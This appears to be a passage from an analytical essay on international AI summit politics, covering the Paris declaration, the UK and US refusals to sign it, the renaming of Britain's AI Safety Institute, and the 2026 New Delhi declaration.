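The Seoul summit added opportunity to the safety agenda. Opportunity then became the focus of the main programme in Paris, though safety was still discussed at side events and mentioned briefly in the declaration.

Critics of this change wanted different things. Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity" because it paid too little attention to where the technology was heading. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute was more concerned about bias, cybersecurity and data privacy, and told Davies that "action" should include repairing harms that already exist. Jessica Galissaire, of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, said the signatories had "just committed to talking more" about fundamental rights.

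This split is the best evidence that safety in general received less attention. Leslie and Galissaire should have been pleased if the organisers had merely swapped distant fears for present harms, but they were not. RUSI also found discussion of current harms "notably muted". Even Tasioulas and colleagues, who were glad to hear less about existential threats, thought the summit was a missed opportunity because the leading democracies did not agree on a common approach to regulation.

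Others welcomed the change without reservation. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, praised the speech as a rejection of Europe's risk-averse regulation. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, called it a "much-needed paradigm shift". The Chamber speaks for businesses that would gain from lighter rules, but its side has a serious argument that delay also does harm if AI can improve medicine or make people richer. Li made a milder case. She found the summit energising because so many leaders were trying to understand the technology, and she wanted guardrails that still protected innovation.

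These are good reasons to put opportunity on the agenda, but weaker reasons to move the scientific report to a back room, because governments can hardly judge the value of a delay without knowing the risks.

Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) later linked to the preview in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*, a critical essay on the whole summit series from the AI Now Institute. They argued that the original vision of a safety summit had been "diluted", first to action and then to impact, but they probably didn't link to the preview to support that claim. The essay's links follow the order of its text, and this one falls between the links for the New Delhi summit and the Bletchley Declaration. There, they write that the attendance of technology bosses made the summits "frenzied media events", and the preview's guest list supports the part about attendance. The link therefore doesn't prove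 that researchers rely on the BBC's account of the decline of safety.

Deshmukh and colleagues did not want a return to Bletchley either. They thought the summits' formal promises covered a narrow range of future risks and neglected jobs, competition and children's safety online.

### The AI Safety Institute's new name

On 14 February, three days after the Paris summit, Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that Britain's AI Safety Institute was now the AI Security Institute. Reich presented this as part of the same shift away from safety. That is plausible, but the summit can hardly have caused the change, since a new name and a new team working with the Home Office would have taken longer than three days to arrange.

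The government announced changes to the institute but also said its work would stay the same. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a team to tackle criminal misuse of AI, including its use to make child sexual abuse images, and closer ties with the defence and intelligence world. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Yet Kyle said in the same press release that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later, Kyle said in a ministerial statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on".

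That may describe what the staff did, but it does not match what ministers promised. When Sunak set up the institute in 2023, he said it would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* cited this remit and quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who feared a whole range of harms would go unaddressed. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK.

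Kyle (2025) replied in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons technology committee. He wrote that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance, which checks that organisations adopt AI responsibly. So the government had not dropped the subject altogether, but the Challenge supports the development of solutions to bias rather than having a specialist public body look for it in the most advanced models.

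The institute kept extreme risks in its remit. In his letter, Kyle cited Bengio's report and said Britain could not risk ignoring the possibility of danger from "the models themselves", as well as from criminals who misuse them. This is close to Hinton's scenario, so the institute kept the part of the broad church that people had found terrifying and gave up a more everyday one. Because the letter covers more than the word "security" suggests, Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) is too sweeping when it describes the British institute and its American counterpart, which was renamed that June, as focusing only on security risks.

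Kyle also differed from Vance in treating safety as a condition of growth. He argued in the letter that Britain could not seize AI's opportunities unless it reduced the risks. The Center for Data Innovation, a pro-technology think tank, thought even this was too cautious. ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025) proposed an "AI Solutions Institute" that would spread good practice in using AI.

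Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, raised a different concern in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025). The military and security services were starting to use frontier models, and she warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could lead to these systems being approved before they were ready. She wanted evaluators who were independent of industry partnerships. The press release that renamed the institute also announced that the government would partner with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, to help the economy grow.

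## Why the UK and the US did not sign in Paris

The UK and the US gave different official reasons for refusing to sign the Paris declaration, although the BBC put both refusals in one headline.

### What the signatories agreed to

The official text, on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), lists six priorities. The signatories wanted to widen access to AI to reduce digital divides, and to ensure that AI is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". They also wanted innovation without market concentration, a positive effect on jobs, AI that is sustainable "for people and the planet", and better coordination of international governance.

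Little in the declaration required anyone to act. Some founding members launched a platform to support public-interest AI with data, computing power and finance. The signatories recorded that they had discussed energy, which no earlier summit had done, and welcomed an observatory with the International Energy Agency to study AI's energy use. No country had to cap or even report the electricity its data centres used. The signatories also reaffirmed a commitment to start two UN projects, a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel. On safety, they praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity". The declaration does not mention national security.

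The Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), a note to member states, classes the declaration as a "non-binding instrument" and shows that the European Commission had the final version by 4 February, a week before the summit ended. Transformer's *Leaked* published a draft dated 30 January that matches the final text almost word for word. When Downing Street, the prime minister's office, called the discussions "pretty live" on 11 February, the open question was probably who would sign.

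Reports differ on the number of signatories. The official list has 60, made up of 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. Figueiredo and Hersey (2025), in *UK just ‘didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*, gave the same breakdown that evening, so the BBC's figure of 60 countries was slightly wrong. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* counted 61 countries, Dawn's *UK, US refuse to sign AI declaration* (2025) reported 61 signatories, and HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reported 64. The counts probably differ because some signatories joined late. According to The Guardian's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on ‘inclusive’ AI* (2025), the French president's office said more countries might sign in the hours after the summit.

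### Two versions of the BBC report

The Star, a Kenyan newspaper, preserved an early version of the BBC report, stamped 18:27 on 11 February (15:27 in London, if the stamp is in Nairobi time). In this version, Downing Street said it "hadn't been able to agree all parts" of the declaration and would sign only what was in the national interest. Readers learned almost nothing from this, because any government would say the same about any document. Another BBC version, excerpted by the American site OODA Loop, added that Downing Street had not said which parts it objected to.

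Readers of The Star's copy had to infer Britain's motive for not signing from the rest of the report. It included Vance's attack on regulation, a line about Britain trying to stay on good terms with the Trump administration during a dispute over steel tariffs, and finally the analysis, which portrayed America as very much in charge. A reasonable reader would have concluded that Britain was following Washington. The BBC never claimed this, but it gave readers little other explanation.

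Downing Street had given a fuller explanation by 16:54, when LBC published *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). The BBC probably didn't have it when the early version went out. In the later BBC version, the government said it agreed with much of the declaration but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on the "harder questions" about national security. A spokesperson added, "This isn't about the US". The surviving copy of this version does not include the analysis. Its readers would have concluded that Britain had its own reason for not signing. They might not have found that reason convincing, because the BBC also quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with.

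On 12 February, the Ghana News Agency ran a shortened version of the later BBC report that ends after a trade body's praise for the decision. It covers the government's concerns in one sentence and omits the denial about the US and Birtwistle's doubts.

### The American refusal

Reuters reported that the US gave no immediate reason for not signing, and Law Gazette wrote that the US had "declined to set out its reasons". The BBC implied that Vance's complaints about regulation explained the decision, but the declaration did not commit its signatories to regulate anything. Vance even told the summit that international regulatory regimes were necessary, provided they fostered AI instead of strangling it.

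The statement's wording is a better explanation. CSIS reported that the Americans had objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and to references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Before Downing Street confirmed its own decision, LBC carried a Press Association story about American concerns over the phrase "sustainable and inclusive AI". Transformer had predicted the problem when it published the draft. Neither version of the BBC report mentions the wording, so readers could easily think the US had rejected a set of rules.

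A French commentary in Worldcrunch argued that the real problem was the administration's worldview, and later American statements support this. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that existential risk was an "ideological fixation", as were social equity and climate "catastrophism", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, complained that climate and equity become excuses for centralised control. He also accused the UN's Global Dialogue, which the Paris signatories had promised to start, of maintaining an "atmosphere of fear". Officials may revise their reasons afterwards, but these objections closely match the contents of the Paris text.

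### The British refusal

The text gives some support to the official British explanation, since it does not address national security and its paragraph on governance mostly recognises a need for dialogue and "global reflection". Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that the draft contained nothing concrete about government testing of AI systems, which was Britain's speciality. Ministers later repeated the explanation, Vallance (2025) on 26 February in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to a parliamentary question, and Twycross (2025) in nearly the same words in a letter that July.

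But no minister publicly named a sentence that Britain wanted to change. Vallance's written answer did not say whether the government would suggest amendments, although the question had asked. Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025) records that in the House of Lords on 29 April, the Liberal Democrat peer Baroness Kramer asked him directly which words the government had wanted removed, and he offered to write to her with "the precise details". His offer suggests that the government had objected to specific words. So does another written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, 2025), in which the minister Feryal Clark said Britain had "worked hard to agree text" and failed. Vallance's letter, if he sent it, would be better evidence of the government's objections than its public statements.

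The official reason also explains why Britain might have wanted a better declaration, but it explains less well why Britain refused to sign this one. A country can sign a non-binding text and say it hoped for more. Ukraine, Poland and South Korea have obvious reasons to care about national security, and all three signed.

Many people suspected that Britain was staying close to Washington. The Press Association mentioned reports that Britain would refuse to sign after the US raised concerns. Before the summit, Bradley had said that Britain should "strongly consider also declining" if signing was not in the new administration's interests. A Labour MP told The Guardian that Britain had "little strategic room but to be downstream of the US", and worried that American AI firms might stop engaging with British regulators if the country looked too restrictive. The government also had an obvious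 reason to avoid a quarrel, since steel tariffs were on the way.

Downing Street denied that it had followed Washington. So did Alex Norris, a minister, who said the next day that the government decides according to "what's best for the British people", as LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration* (2025) reports. These denials are weak evidence, because a government that had followed Washington would have issued them too. Starmer's spokesperson also told reporters that they were "not aware of the US reasons or position". That is hard to believe, because the press was already reporting American concerns about the wording, though the spokesperson may have meant only that the US had given no official reason.

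The agreements Britain did support in Paris are better evidence against the suspicion. It joined a coalition for sustainable AI, backed a statement on cybersecurity and, according to Clark, signed an agreement on AI's effects on the workforce. France launched the coalition with 91 partners, only ten of them countries, according to the French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025). A government anxious to avoid any language that annoyed Washington would probably not have joined.

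The coalition also counts against the idea that Britain was worried about limits on energy. That idea comes from UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, whose chief executive, Tim Flagg, questioned how to balance environmental responsibility with the industry's need for more energy. Flagg was describing his members' concerns and did not claim to know why the government had refused. Ministers did want more data centres, and were inviting local authorities to bid for "AI growth zones" at the time, but no official gave energy as a reason for refusing, and the declaration contained no energy limits.

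Energy is therefore the weakest of the three explanations. British officials probably did find the text thin, as many safety campaigners did, and the American refusal made it easier to act on that view. Britain would have snubbed France almost alone if it had refused without the US, and signing would have put it at odds with its closest ally. Nobody in government has confirmed this account, but it fits the evidence better than either the official explanation or simple obedience to Washington.

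### The reactions the BBC chose

The early version quoted one outside reaction, from Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact, who said Britain risked undercutting its "hard-won credibility" on safe and trustworthy AI. The quotation came from a Full Fact press release, *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), which several other outlets also used. Full Fact campaigns against misinformation, and risks to "information integrity" were the only AI risks that signatories specifically promised to keep addressing. The BBC could have pointed out that this gave Full Fact a particular interest in the declaration.

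The BBC made the later version fairer by adding Birtwistle and UKAI. That version had two critics of the decision and one supporter, who welcomed it partly because it preserved opportunities to work with American partners. Readers could still easily assume that people who cared about safety wanted Britain to sign and that businesses did not.

Many safety campaigners criticised the declaration. CSIS reported that the Future of Life Institute had urged countries not to sign it. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI told Transformer that the draft was "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". Even Gaia Marcus, the director of Birtwistle's own institute, told Computer Weekly that the statement failed to build on the safety commitments of earlier summits. Quoting one of these critics would have shown BBC readers that a government could refuse to sign because the text did too little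 about safety. Downing Street was giving a similar reason, although it spoke of security rather than safety.

The Guardian covered the British motive better. It quoted a government source who said the declaration was not strong enough on security, and then the Labour MP who thought Britain had little choice, so readers could compare the official account with a sceptical one from the governing party. Computer Weekly quoted more critics, including Jeni Tennison of the non-profit Connected by Data, who wondered whether Britain was "simply trying to stay on the good side of Trump and US investors", and Mike Bracken of the consultancy Public Digital, who thought the money and institutions launched in Paris mattered far more than the communique. But it reported only Downing Street's national-interest line, not the fuller explanation. The later BBC version gave a better account of what the British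 government said, but explained poorly why the Americans refused.

### New Delhi, a year later

Both governments endorsed the declaration at the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 endorsers, with the UK at number 88 and the US at 89. The others are 88 countries, the EU and a UN agency for agricultural development. This total also rose over time. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), from India's state broadcaster, reported 88 endorsers on 21 February, and the copy on the Embassy of India in Belgrade's website, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), lists 89.

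The text was much easier for Washington to accept. It uses "voluntary" ten times, compared with once in the Paris declaration, and includes assurances about "national sovereignty" and national laws. It omits the words "inclusive" and "sustainable", which were in the Paris title, as well as "governance", "safety" and any mention of human rights, gender equality or the UN's Global Dialogue. As in Paris, the endorsers wanted affordable access to AI and acknowledged its growing demands on energy and natural resources. The drafters had settled nearly all the wording by 10 February, when EU delegations received a revised draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026).

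*Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, suggests that the US may support voluntary, non-binding cooperation while opposing formal global governance. But the Paris declaration was also non-binding, so this cannot fully explain why the US endorsed the New Delhi declaration and not the Paris one. The vocabulary and UN commitments that the New Delhi text left out probably mattered more. Kratsios told delegates in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI", and his government could endorse that text without contradicting him. China's signature in Paris is unlikely to have been the main obstacle, because China also endorsed the New Delhi text, as did Russia and Iran.

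Britain's endorsement is harder to reconcile with its complaints in Paris. The New Delhi declaration offers no clarity on global governance, and on security it goes little further than noting that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". By the standard Downing Street set in 2025, Britain had at least as much reason to refuse in New Delhi as in Paris. Ministers could reply that the Paris text tied them to a UN process whose shape was still unclear, whereas the New Delhi text left governance alone. Britain made the same choice as the US both times, which fits the suspicion that it was following Washington. But the New Delhi declaration was so mild that most of the 90 countries that endorsed it did not need an American example to do so.
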